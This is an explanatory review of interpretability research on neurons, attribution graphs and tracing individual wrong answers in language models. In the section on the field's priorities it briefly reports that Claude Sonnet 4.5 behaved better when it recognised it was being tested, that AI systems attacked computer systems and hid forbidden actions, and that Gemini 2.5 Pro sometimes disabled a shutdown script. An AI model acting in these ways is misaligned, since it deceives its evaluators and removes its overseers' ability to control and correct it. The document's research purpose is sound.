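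He blames the unreadable last layer of the original Inception on the network's architecture. When he retrained the network with improvements that later became standard, using the same size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for cars in general where a larger version had neurons for particular kinds of car. Under superposition, we would expect the smaller versions to mix more unrelated things in each neuron. This comparison is the most persuasive part of the essay because the two theories predict different results.

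His main idea about language models is that neurons start by detecting one pattern and develop others from it during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw the neuron only after training might think the patterns were unrelated.

A neuron in a modern language model can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. Cammarata calls each side a pole and counts the two separately. From preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, he estimates that about 90 percent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7 percent have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand 2 to 4 percent.

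Cammarata warns against taking these percentages too literally. They depend on what counts as one job and on how many of a neuron's weak activations are included. For example, one neuron's strongest activations are about the Titanic, while its weaker ones include other voyages and steam engines. He wanted to leave the figures out, but early readers felt lost without a rough number. In the small samples he examined more closely, about 97 percent of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, judging by their strong activations.

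Another difficulty is that people who look for a connection between two topics can often find one. Someone who has watched the neuron grow can see how "Iy" and "do it yourself" are related, but few people would have predicted the second from the first. An investigator needs a description good enough to predict when the neuron will be active.

### Tests on a language model

Cammarata's conclusion had some earlier support. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do, with no second network to train. In November, Goodfire published more direct tests. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token through only some of its groups of neurons, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*.

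They first set the weakest 92.2 percent of these neurons' activations to zero each time the model ran. The model's loss on text rose by only 2.9 percent. Most of the influence came from activations in the top or bottom 3 percent of a neuron's range.

Next, they traced which earlier parts activated each neuron and which later parts used its output, and grouped the cases that worked alike. Most neurons had only one group, or one group that mattered far more than the others. This grouping is a better test of polysemanticity than whether the activating texts seem related, because it depends on what the neuron does in the computation. Some neurons were still polysemantic by this test.

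AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. Another model then used the descriptions to tell passages that activated a neuron from random text, and was right 95 percent of the time. This is fairly easy with random text, since a passage about Colorado is easier to tell from a recipe than from a passage about Utah. A more demanding test was to switch a neuron off and replace its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73 percent of the damage that could be repaired. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

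Together, these results make it hard to argue that neurons are generally unreadable. They give less reason to think that errors can be explained. Strong activations may account for most of a model's behavior on average, but a mistake can depend on a small difference between two nearly equal scores. The smallest AlgZoo network, for instance, made mistakes only on near-ties. If weak activations determine the outcome of near-ties in a language model, a description of the strong ones will miss the cause of the error.

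The choice of texts also matters. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), a LessWrong post by testingthewaters, asks which texts Goodfire used and proposes trying gibberish, jailbreaks, and prompts containing new patterns that the model has to learn on the spot. It also suggests checking whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. Both suggestions are useful for studying errors, since people most want explanations when a model does something unexpected on an unusual input.

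### What a neuron adds to the output

The studies that made neurons look incoherent mostly described them by the texts that activate them, but researchers can also describe a neuron by what it contributes once it is active. The model multiplies the neuron's fixed list of numbers by its activation and adds the result to the running list for that token. Shone and Dunlap (2026) translated these contributions into words in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) had introduced at Anthropic in July in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

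The lens shows which words a list of activations in the middle of a model tends to make the model produce, now or later in the text. Researchers first calculate how much a tiny change to each number in that list would change each number in the final lists, for the same token and all later ones. The resulting table of rates is called a Jacobian. They average these tables over many token positions in a thousand prompts:

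Jₗ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t), for all t′ ≥ t

Here h(l, t) is the list of activations at layer l for token t, and h(final, t′) is the list at the final layer for the same or a later token. Researchers read a new list by multiplying it by Jₗ and then applying the model's final steps. The tokens with the highest scores are the readout.

Suppose raising one activation by 0.01 raises the logit for "Paris" by 0.03 in one prompt and by 0.01 in another. The rates are 3 and 1, which average 2, so an activation of 1.5 counts for 3 points towards "Paris" (leaving out a rescaling step). The averaging is meant to separate a general tendency to mention Paris from effects specific to one prompt.

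In one demonstration, Gurnee and colleagues asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and "introspect deeply". The readouts included "halfway" and "done", neither of which appeared in the prompt or the answer.

Gurnee and colleagues call the lens imperfect. Its basic form can only name concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model's layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, traced some of the noise to token positions whose rates distort the average. Their J++ lens sorts activations into clusters, calculates a table for each, and in practice mostly discards the clusters that give poor readouts. It revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the basic lens. Any such average may still be inaccurate for the one unusual prompt on which a model went wrong.

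Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, that adds "John" both when the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the texts that activate this neuron doesn't mention "John". The neuron outputs the same name each time, even though its inputs seem to mix unrelated topics.

In about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time. This count would not include a neuron that contributed one concept in one context and an unrelated concept in another. It could also miss contributions that no single token names. Still, the finding makes it easier to interpret a particular answer, which depends on what the neuron added on that occasion.

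Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. To test how models store facts, they switched neurons off. They usually had to switch off many before a model got a fact wrong, though most of those neurons represented related concepts. A factual error may therefore not come from any single neuron.

In a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), the same researchers tested neurons on practical tasks. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, a weakness they share with sparse autoencoders. Adjusting neurons changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did, and neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received extra training. Unlike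 autoencoders, neurons need no training beyond the model's own.

### From named parts to a computation

The news site newsroomamerica.com, in *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), summarised an MIT Technology Review report on sceptics of Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch and said it did not make the underlying problems any easier. Nanda found it interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of ARC, which published AlgZoo, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of leading models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field.

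Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far. He said he had not offered a full solution, and that it remains unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. Goodfire's measurements, which came out three weeks later, partly address the complaint that he had only a hunch, but they don't address Potts's other point or Hilton's.

Cammarata and Hilton give very different figures because they are measuring different things. Cammarata recognises the main job of 90 percent of neuron poles, a figure that measures whether a person can name what a part does. Hilton puts understanding below 0.01 percent, which makes sense if understanding means knowing how the parts work together to produce the output, the standard ARC applies to its tiny networks. There is no agreed way to calculate such a percentage for a large model, so Hilton's figure is best read as "almost nothing".

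The husky formula shows the difference on a small scale. Its two parts have clear names, "snow" and "blue eyes", but we can't predict from the names alone how the classifier will label a blue-eyed husky in the snow, because the label depends on the weights and the constant. A different constant can reverse the answer without changing what either part means. Ten thousand neurons would have about 50 million pairs that might interact, before counting larger groups or the attention steps that move information between tokens.

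This gap has already misled researchers working on much simpler networks. The two teams that studied rearrangements of five objects both described individual neurons correctly but proposed different algorithms. The J-lens has a similar limit. According to a comment on LessWrong's page for *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, the lens finds the variables a model uses, but not the algorithm that computes them. For example, it may show that a model represented "halfway", but not how the model computed it.

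Readable parts are still useful for investigating errors. An investigator who finds that a "John" neuron was active during a wrong answer can test whether it contributed to the error by switching it off and seeing whether the answer changes. This takes far less work than describing the whole model. But the test doesn't show why the neuron was active or how the model would have answered a slightly different prompt.

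### How much understanding to aim for

In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of the "tantalizing possibility" that researchers might understand how AI systems work internally before those systems become overwhelmingly powerful. By the end of 2026, two of the field's best-known teams had moved away from trying to explain whole models.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025 by Nanda and seven colleagues, said they had been disappointed by progress towards full reverse engineering, including their own. Sparse autoencoders left errors that showed no sign of going away. Experiments that disabled one part of a model were hard to interpret because other parts often compensated. Most methods also struggled with large models that write long chains of reasoning and use tools.

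The team now starts from a practical problem and tries the simplest method first. Its main example was a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at Anthropic. The model had appeared to stop misbehaving in safety tests, but it had also become better at recognising when it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from the model's activations, the rate of misbehaviour rose from 0 to about 8 percent. They had found the direction by comparing a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

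Nanda and colleagues called ambitious work one bet among several and did not say it should stop. They wanted people to judge it by whether it helps with concrete tasks. They had spent much of 2024 reducing the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders, and looking back, they could not say what a given reduction had taught them.

Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that the team had mainly aimed to understand models fully, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on basic research into how models think and generalise.

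One reason Lindsey gives is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and people need to find out why. Another is that models' written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's.

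The two teams therefore disagree somewhat about how much internal evidence is needed. Google DeepMind stressed how much researchers could learn without looking inside a model. Its researchers read Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning to find out why it sometimes disabled a shutdown script, and concluded that conflicting instructions were the cause. Once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. Lindsey expects this kind of investigation to become less reliable as models write down less of their reasoning.

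*The pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns against the pragmatic approach of measuring progress by results on practical tasks. It argues that methods for looking inside a model take many resources and have to compete with less demanding methods that only use its outputs. The research that performs best on the tasks then survives, even if other research would have produced more understanding. A study of how a model does arithmetic might never improve results on a safety test but still provide concepts that later researchers need.

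The neuron results also weaken one reason for giving up. Google DeepMind listed superposition and the errors of sparse autoencoders among the main obstacles. Researchers who can work with neurons directly avoid the autoencoder errors and perhaps much of the problem of superposition. Cammarata proposes using large numbers of AI agents to study and experiment on neurons, which was not realistic when the field turned to autoencoders. But the agents would still have to explain how the neurons work together, and Nanda did not think the new evidence changed much.

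Although Marks defended sparse autoencoders against the DeepMind test, he doubts that exhaustive understanding is much more useful than a rough one. He argues that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, a vague version should be useful already. He is probably right about explaining a known mistake, because an investigator can form a rough hypothesis and test it on that case. The case for exhaustive understanding is stronger when nobody has seen the mistake yet, because a rough account of the parts that were active on familiar prompts can't rule out a different failure on an unfamiliar one.

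## How is one wrong answer traced through a language model?

A language model writes one token at a time, so researchers usually start explaining a wrong answer by looking for the token where it went wrong. They pick a better token for that position and measure the difference between the model's scores for the two. Then they look for the parts of the network that produced the difference.

### Finding the wrong token

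Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a simple example in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*. A prompt asked for an itinerary for a trip to Japan, in Shakespearean style and without commas. The small model Qwen3-0.6B began its answer with "In the land of thy golden halls" followed by a comma, which is the first wrong token. The word "and" would have obeyed the instruction, so it can serve as the correct alternative.

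The investigator now subtracts the wrong token's logit from the correct token's logit. This logit difference is negative when the model gives the wrong token a higher probability. Each point changes the odds between the two tokens by a factor of about 2.7, so at −1 the comma is about 2.7 times as likely as "and", and at −5 it is almost 150 times as likely.

Whatever the two options share cancels out, as with Miller's contrastive questions. For example, a part of the network that raises the scores of everything that can follow a noun adds the same amount to both logits, so their difference stays the same.

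### Copying an activation from a correct run

Activation patching needs two nearly identical prompts, one that the model gets wrong and one that it gets right. In an invented example, a model completes "My friend lives in Lyon. The capital of France is" with "Lyon", but answers "Paris" if the friend lives in Rome. If both prompts have the same number of tokens, every activation in one run has a counterpart in the other. The researcher stores the activations from the Rome prompt, runs the Lyon prompt again, and overwrites one activation with its stored counterpart. The model then computes everything after that point as usual.

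| Run | Logit for "Paris" minus logit for "Lyon" |
|---|---|
| Correct run (Rome) | +2.0 |
| Failing run (Lyon) | −1.0 |
| Failing run with one activation copied from the correct run | +1.4 |

The correct and failing runs are 3.0 apart, and the copied activation moved the failing run by 2.4:

share restored = (1.4 − (−1.0)) / (2.0 − (−1.0)) = 2.4 / 3.0 = 80%

The difference is now positive, so "Paris" has become the more likely answer. Researchers often start by copying a token's whole list of activations at one layer. They repeat this for every token and layer, then test smaller parts where the effect was large. The shares need not add up to 100 percent. For example, if the copied activation affects the answer through another activation in a later layer, copying either one alone may restore 80 percent.

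The choice of second prompt determines what the experiment can find. Comparing Lyon with Rome reveals the parts that respond to the friend's city. It won't reveal that the model only weakly associates France with Paris, because that weakness is present in both runs. For real failures, a suitable second prompt can also be hard to write, for example when the task fills thousands of tokens and the near-copy has to be one the model will get right.

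### Switching parts off and estimating the effect

In ablation, which doesn't require a second prompt, the researcher switches off one part of the network and measures the logit difference again. Switching a part off means either setting its activation to zero or replacing it with its average over many texts. If switching off a neuron in the failing run raises the difference from −1.0 to +0.3, the neuron was contributing to the error. Using the average is often safer because some activations are hardly ever zero, and the rest of the model may respond oddly to a value it never received in training.

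Both methods take a separate run for every part tested, so testing 100,000 neurons on one prompt takes 100,000 runs. In *circuit-tracer*, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) write that this takes a lot of compute even for small models.

Gradient-based attribution replaces these runs with an estimate. The calculation that training uses to adjust the weights can also work out, in a single backward pass through the network, how fast the logit difference would change with each activation. Multiplying this slope by the change in the activation gives the estimated effect of patching:

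estimated effect = (activation in correct run − activation in failing run) × slope

The estimate is accurate if the slope stays the same over the whole change, but networks contain many thresholds. Suppose an activation has no effect on the logit difference until it reaches 1, and beyond that adds 2 per unit. It is 0.5 in the failing run and 2 in the correct run. Patching would raise the logit difference by 2, but the slope at 0.5 is zero, so the estimate is zero. Integrated gradients averages the slope at many points between the two values. Here the slope is zero for the first third of the change and 2 for the rest, so it averages about 1.33. Multiplying that average by the change of 1.5 gives the correct answer of 2. This takes more computation than using a single slope but far less than patching every part. A common compromise is to rank all the parts with gradients and then patch only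 the highest-ranked ones.

In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) use training to rank a model's parts. Their method adjusts a score for each part until the highest-scoring parts can produce the right behaviour while the others take their values from a different prompt. It scored 5.6 on a standard benchmark for locating circuits, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. But it learns from many pairs of prompts for the same task, so it is better suited to a recurring kind of error than to a single unexplained answer.

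### Attribution graphs

Patching can show that a part of the model mattered without showing what activated it or what it affected. An attribution graph is a diagram of these connections for one prompt and one output token. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the best-known version in *Circuit Tracing* (2025).

They first trained a more readable substitute for the model's feed-forward steps, called a cross-layer transcoder. Like a sparse autoencoder, it has a large dictionary of features, but instead of rebuilding the activations it receives, it takes what goes into a feed-forward step and predicts what comes out. In the cross-layer version, a feature reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the predicted output at that layer and all later ones:

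predicted output at layer l = W(1→l) a(1) + W(2→l) a(2) + … + W(l→l) a(l)

Here a(k) is the list of feature activations at layer k, and W(k→l) holds the weights that turn them into a contribution to layer l. The replacement model uses the transcoder in place of the feed-forward steps and keeps the original attention steps.

The largest replacement model for a small 18-layer research model predicted the same next token as the original on 50 percent of test prompts. The test was fairly demanding, because it left out easy tokens that the original predicted with more than 80 percent confidence. Even so, a substitute that disagrees with the original half the time can't be relied on to explain a particular answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore adjust it for each prompt:

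1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its activations.
2. They freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier token, along with the rescaling factors.
3. At every layer and token, they add an error node, which supplies the difference between the original output and the transcoder's prediction.

The adjusted model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt because the error nodes supply whatever the transcoder missed, so the match is not evidence that the transcoder is right. The adjustment makes the remaining connections simple enough to calculate directly.

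The nodes of the graph are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the error nodes and the possible output tokens. An edge is one node's direct contribution to another, equal to the first node's activation times the weight between them. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and its weight towards a "say Austin" feature is 0.5, the edge is 2. If a "capital" feature contributes another 1.5 and an error node −0.5, the total input to "say Austin" is 3. To study an error, one can work backwards from the difference between two output logits, a method the circuit-tracer software supports.

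The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so researchers prune the nodes and edges that least influence the output. In one example, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, which means roughly that 87 percent of the input to the nodes that mattered came from features and prompt tokens rather than from error nodes or deleted nodes. Pruning the graph to 55 nodes lowered the score to 0.70, and pruning it to 27 nodes lowered the score to 0.58. Researchers then group similar features by hand and name the groups, which makes the graph easier to read but adds their judgment to it.

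### Checking a graph against the model

In a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model correctly answered "Austin". The graph contained a path from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to support "Austin". It also contained a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" that bypassed "Texas".

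A graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested this path in the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but barely affected the features for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals instead. When the researchers then suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

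Other checks matched the graphs less closely. For 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found one path that calculated the last digit and others that estimated the size of the sum. When they suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, Haiku's answer changed from 95 to 98. It seems to have kept the 90 and added 9 to 9 for the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the 9 in 59 should give 92, but Haiku answered 91. The experiment supports the existence of separate paths, but the graph was not precise enough to predict the wrong answer.

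Across many features, the graph's measure of how strongly one feature influences another correlated at 0.72 with the effect of switching the first feature off. Predictions of an intervention's effects were reasonably accurate one layer later but became much worse in later layers.

Lindsey and colleagues estimated that graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even those show only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The prompts were not a random sample of errors, so we can't estimate from this figure how often the method would explain a mistake.

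### What the graphs leave out

Mistakes on unusual inputs may well be harder to trace than average, because the transcoder learned from ordinary text. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware with scrambled capital letters and spelling. Haiku refused, but almost all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace how the model had recognised the request. A graph also normally shows only active features, so if a model fails because a feature that should have been active was not, the graph will omit that feature unless the investigator already suspects it and adds it.

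Freezing the attention patterns leaves another gap in the explanation. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later continues with "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it also followed "Aunt". The same gap appears in the graph for a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War. The graph shows that the model copied the letter B from the option for 1945, but not how it selected that option.

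Later work has narrowed some of these gaps. Four months after the original papers, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explained attention patterns by the interactions between features and added those interactions to the graphs. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) instead divides attention scores among recognisable features in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-4B. Hanna and colleagues publicly released their software, which works on models with up to 14 billion parameters, although each model still needs a set of transcoders.

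Transcoders may also be unnecessary. In their January paper on neurons, Arora and colleagues used gradients to trace circuits through the model's own neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, kept only the most active neurons at each layer and added a small trained correction. The resulting model matched the original's predictions more closely than a transcoder-based replacement did, but reconstructed the original's activations less accurately.

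Shabalin and Piotrowski also examined 13 published transcoders. In the later layers, around half of all feature activity came from features that closely matched a single neuron. The other features varied more between training runs, which makes them less trustworthy as parts of an explanation. But transcoders were much better than neurons at detecting specific two-word phrases, and some produced graphs in which less of the influence came from error nodes. Neither transcoders nor neurons are clearly better for tracing errors.

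The match rate has not clearly improved. A November review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still reports a rate of about 50 percent when transcoders replace every feed-forward step. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7 percent for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but on a narrow set of prompts.

### Tracing failures on ordinary benchmarks

Most of these demonstrations use short prompts chosen by the researchers. Tan and colleagues, from Microsoft and the Southern University of Science and Technology in China, instead collected failures on four widely used benchmarks. They mostly studied models with fewer than 8 billion parameters because their computing power was limited.

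| Benchmark | Task | Model that failed | Failures collected | Average input, in tokens | Failures with a usable token pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | Qwen3-0.6B | 265 | 54 | 20.8% |
| GAIA2 | Acting as an agent with simulated apps | Qwen3-4B | 300 | 12,374 | 17.0% |
| MATH | Mathematics | Qwen3-0.6B | 91 | 116 | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus | Writing code | Qwen3-0.6B | 270 | 169 | 19.6% |

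A usable pair had to meet strict conditions. Four larger language models each proposed the first wrong token, and people checked the cases in which at least two agreed. The alternative had to put the answer back on course when the researchers substituted it and let the model continue. The wrong token also had to lead by more than one logit point, partly because rounding inside the computer can shift a logit difference by about 0.5. This last rule excluded 13 percent of the MATH failures as near-ties. (The percentages in the table imply about 145 usable pairs outside GAIA2, but the paper's appendix counts only 57, so the exact numbers are uncertain.)

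Tan and colleagues traced the gap between the two tokens with AttnLRP, a form of layer-wise relevance propagation. The method starts with the logit difference at the output and passes it backwards, dividing each part's share among the inputs that produced it. Suppose a neuron has a share of 10, and its two inputs contributed 6 and −1 to its total of 5. The simplest version of the method divides the share in proportion to these contributions, so the first input receives 12 and the second −2. AttnLRP has special rules for attention and needs only one modified backward pass, although its shares don't always add up exactly. It requires no transcoder and can handle inputs of more than 10,000 tokens.

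The result is a map of the prompt showing which words pushed towards the wrong token and which pushed against it. When the map was uninformative, the researchers built a graph in which each node was the whole list of activations for one token at one layer. This graph is much coarser than one whose nodes are individual features.

For IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus, the map alone gave a recognisable explanation in most of the usable cases. The most common pattern was that relevant words had too little influence. In the Japan itinerary, the word "commas" in the instruction barely counted against the comma in Qwen3-0.6B, but in the larger Qwen3-4B it clearly counted against it, as it should.

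Sometimes an irrelevant word had too much influence. In one programming task, the program had to find the even digits between two numbers, a and b, which could come in either order. It therefore had to start from the smaller number, but the model started from a. In the map, this error came largely from the "(a" in the function's first line, which the model seems to have copied.

The graph helped with some of the remaining cases. In one, the model should have started with a double angle bracket but wrote "First", a word from the prompt, with a lead of 5.25 points. Support for the bracket overtook support for "First" at layer 16, but several later layers then added more support to "First". This traces the error to those later layers but does not explain why they did so.

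Many of the mathematical errors remained unexplained even with the graph. In one problem, the model was calculating 1.0175 to the power of 20 and, after correctly writing "1.4", wrote 0 instead of 1 as the next digit. The prompt contained every relevant word, and knowing which words mattered doesn't show where the calculation went wrong. Tan and colleagues suggest that such errors need to be traced at the level of neurons, which they left for later work.

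They tested the maps on 60 failures by hiding the highest-ranked words. On average, they had to hide 1.7 words before the model stopped choosing the wrong token, compared with 3.7 when they ranked the words by ordinary gradients. This is good evidence that the marked words influenced the choice. However, they counted any change of token as a fix, even if the new token was also wrong, and they did not report the effect of hiding random words.

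Interpreting the maps also took judgment. Two people sorted the failures by whether the maps and graphs explained them, and at first they agreed on 47 to 71 percent of cases, depending on the benchmark. After discussing the categories, they agreed on 88 percent of a set of programming failures.

Larger models corrected most of the IFEval failures, and in those models the instructions pushed more strongly towards the correct token. Some shift is inevitable, because the shares divide up a logit difference that has itself moved towards the correct token. The more informative finding is that the instructions, on average, favoured the correct token in the larger models but not in the smallest one.

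### Errors with no single wrong token

Depending on the benchmark, 59 to 83 percent of failures were left out of this analysis. For IFEval and GAIA2, the main reason was that the researchers couldn't find an alternative token that made the answer correct, which ruled out about two-thirds of all failures. For EvalPlus, they couldn't identify the first wrong token in 43 percent of failures.

When a model lacks some knowledge or skill, supplying one correct token often doesn't fix its answer. If it doesn't know how to solve an equation and is given the correct first digit, it will just get the second one wrong. The correct token is easier to find when the model has failed to learn a simple fact, such as the capital of a small province, because the investigator can look it up. Tracing may then show why the model guessed a famous city, but the main cause is that it never learned the right name.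 A researcher can't switch off an activation for a fact the model doesn't have, and there is probably no run with the correct answer to copy activations from.

It can also be hard to locate the error in a long answer. Suppose a model writes that 7 × 8 is 54 and, several lines later, adds 10 to get 64. Tracing the 64 leads back to the 54, which the investigator must then trace too. This works if there is one clear mistake, but an essay can drift off its subject through sentences that each follow reasonably from the last. A summary that omits an important warning may contain no wrong token, and a line of code may be wrong only in combination with another line written much later.

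Tan and colleagues reduced this difficulty by turning off the models' written reasoning on every benchmark except GAIA2. When they turned it back on for 21 IFEval failures, the annotations stayed the same in 16. In four, the model took a different approach and the token pair changed. In the last, it never stopped generating text.

One proposed extension relaxes the requirement that the alternative token must make the answer correct. In a trial on 12 failures, other plausible alternatives gave similar maps, with about 7.5 of the ten most influential words in common. This change could let the method cover more failures caused by limited ability, but it still assumes that the error begins at one token. For errors that build up gradually, another proposal is to compare whole phrases or reasoning steps. The investigator would then have to choose which of many acceptable steps to compare with the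 one the model wrote, and a different choice could lead to a different explanation.

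## Which mistakes have been explained from the inside?

Researchers have had the most success explaining errors that recur, because they can compare many prompts the model gets wrong with similar prompts it gets right. They usually test an explanation by trying to correct the error inside the model, though a successful correction is much stronger evidence in some cases than in others.

### Inventing a paper for a famous researcher

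When asked to name one paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, who is less well known, it apologised and said it could not confidently name one. Lindsey and colleagues, who include Batson, wanted to know why it hadn't also apologised when asked about Karpathy.

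When a user asked which sport "Michael Batkin" plays, a group of "can't answer" features pushed the model towards an apology. These features seem to be active by default whenever someone asks the assistant a question, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. When the question was about Michael Jordan, "known answer" features suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model answered "basketball".

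To test this, the researchers activated the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt, which made Haiku name a seemingly random sport. Suppressing them in the Jordan prompt sometimes made it reply with words like "Hypothetical". Several of the same features were active in the Karpathy prompt, though more weakly than for Jordan, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. So it appears that Haiku recognised Karpathy's name and that this switched off the default refusal, even though the model did not have the fact it needed. A well-known paper in Karpathy's field was then a plausible guess.

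Other work supports the idea of such a switch. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando et al., 2025) found directions inside a model that indicate whether it recognises a person or a film. Adjusting these directions could make the model refuse questions about familiar subjects or invent details about unfamiliar ones. *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know* (Cheang, Chan et al., 2025) argues that a model's internal states reflect how it recalls knowledge, not whether the result is true. If so, investigators may find little inside the model that distinguishes a confident false answer from a confident true one.

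The Karpathy explanation passed an intervention test, but only on one naturally occurring error. The edits had to be much stronger than the features' normal activations, and activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Haiku refuse the Jordan question. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. They also did not explain why recognising Karpathy's name activated features for knowing the answer to a question about his papers.

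### Wrong answers for people with harmful plans

In an informal update from Anthropic's interpretability team, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) collected 129 two-option questions that Haiku answered correctly. When they added a sentence to each question suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1 percent, about what guessing would give.

Attribution graphs normally leave out how attention selects a token, so the researchers studied that step separately. An attention step has several heads. Each head scores every earlier token, and the score determines how much information the head takes from that token. The score depends on how well features at the current position (the query) match features at the earlier token (the key). On ordinary multiple-choice questions, a query feature for needing an answer matches a key feature for "correct answer",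 so some heads select the correct option and copy its letter.

With a harmful purpose in the prompt, a second interaction lowers some of these scores. A query feature that Goel and colleagues call "refuse and redirect" interacts negatively with key features that detect harm. In ordinary text, it is active when the model detects a harmful request and offers a safer alternative. These invented scores show how the wrong option can win:

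| Contribution to the attention score | Correct option | Wrong option |
|---|---|---|
| Match with "correct answer" | +3.0 | +1.0 |
| Interaction between refusal and harm | −2.5 | −0.2 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Without the harmful purpose, the correct option would have won by 3.0 to 1.0.

Goel and colleagues also found evidence against three other explanations. The harmful context usually didn't change which option the model represented as correct, since the "correct answer" feature was still more active on the correct option in 93 percent of cases. A later layer doesn't seem to have reversed a correct choice by the heads, because the heads themselves often attended more to the wrong option. The refusal feature probably didn't act directly on the "correct answer" features either, because the researchers found almost no interaction between them. The refusal feature's interaction with harm detection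 was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for random pairs of features.

Suppressing the "refuse and redirect" feature raised accuracy from 48.1 to 93 percent, or from about 62 correct answers to 120. Suppressing it only in the queries of some middle-layer attention heads worked just as well, which is good evidence that the feature acts through attention. In another test, the researchers left that feature alone and made the model represent the wrong option as more harmful. If the explanation is right, the heads should then attend less to that option and accuracy should rise. It rose to 81 percent.

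One would also expect making the correct option look less harmful to help, but it did not reliably do so. The researchers suggest that the model may detect harm with several features across many layers, so that suppressing one leaves the others in place. They used the same 129 questions to find the refusal feature and to test it, and they asked readers to treat the work as preliminary. They also don't know how the behaviour arose. The base model, before the training that turns it into an assistant, answers all 129 questions correctly even with the harmful sentences added.

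### Finding the first answer too late

Models can also fail at questions that combine two facts they have. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to get from the song to John Lennon and from Lennon to Yoko Ono. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) studied 202 to 595 failures in each of six open models, all on questions whose two halves the model could answer separately.

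To find out when a model had identified Lennon, researchers copied activations from the word "Imagine" into a different prompt that led the model to describe what they represented. If it described John Lennon, the activations must have contained that information. The intermediate answer, such as Lennon, usually appeared in the early layers, and the final answer appeared later, at the last word of the question. In LLaMA 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the intermediate answer first appeared at layer 8.9 on average when the model was right and at layer 11.9 when it was wrong.

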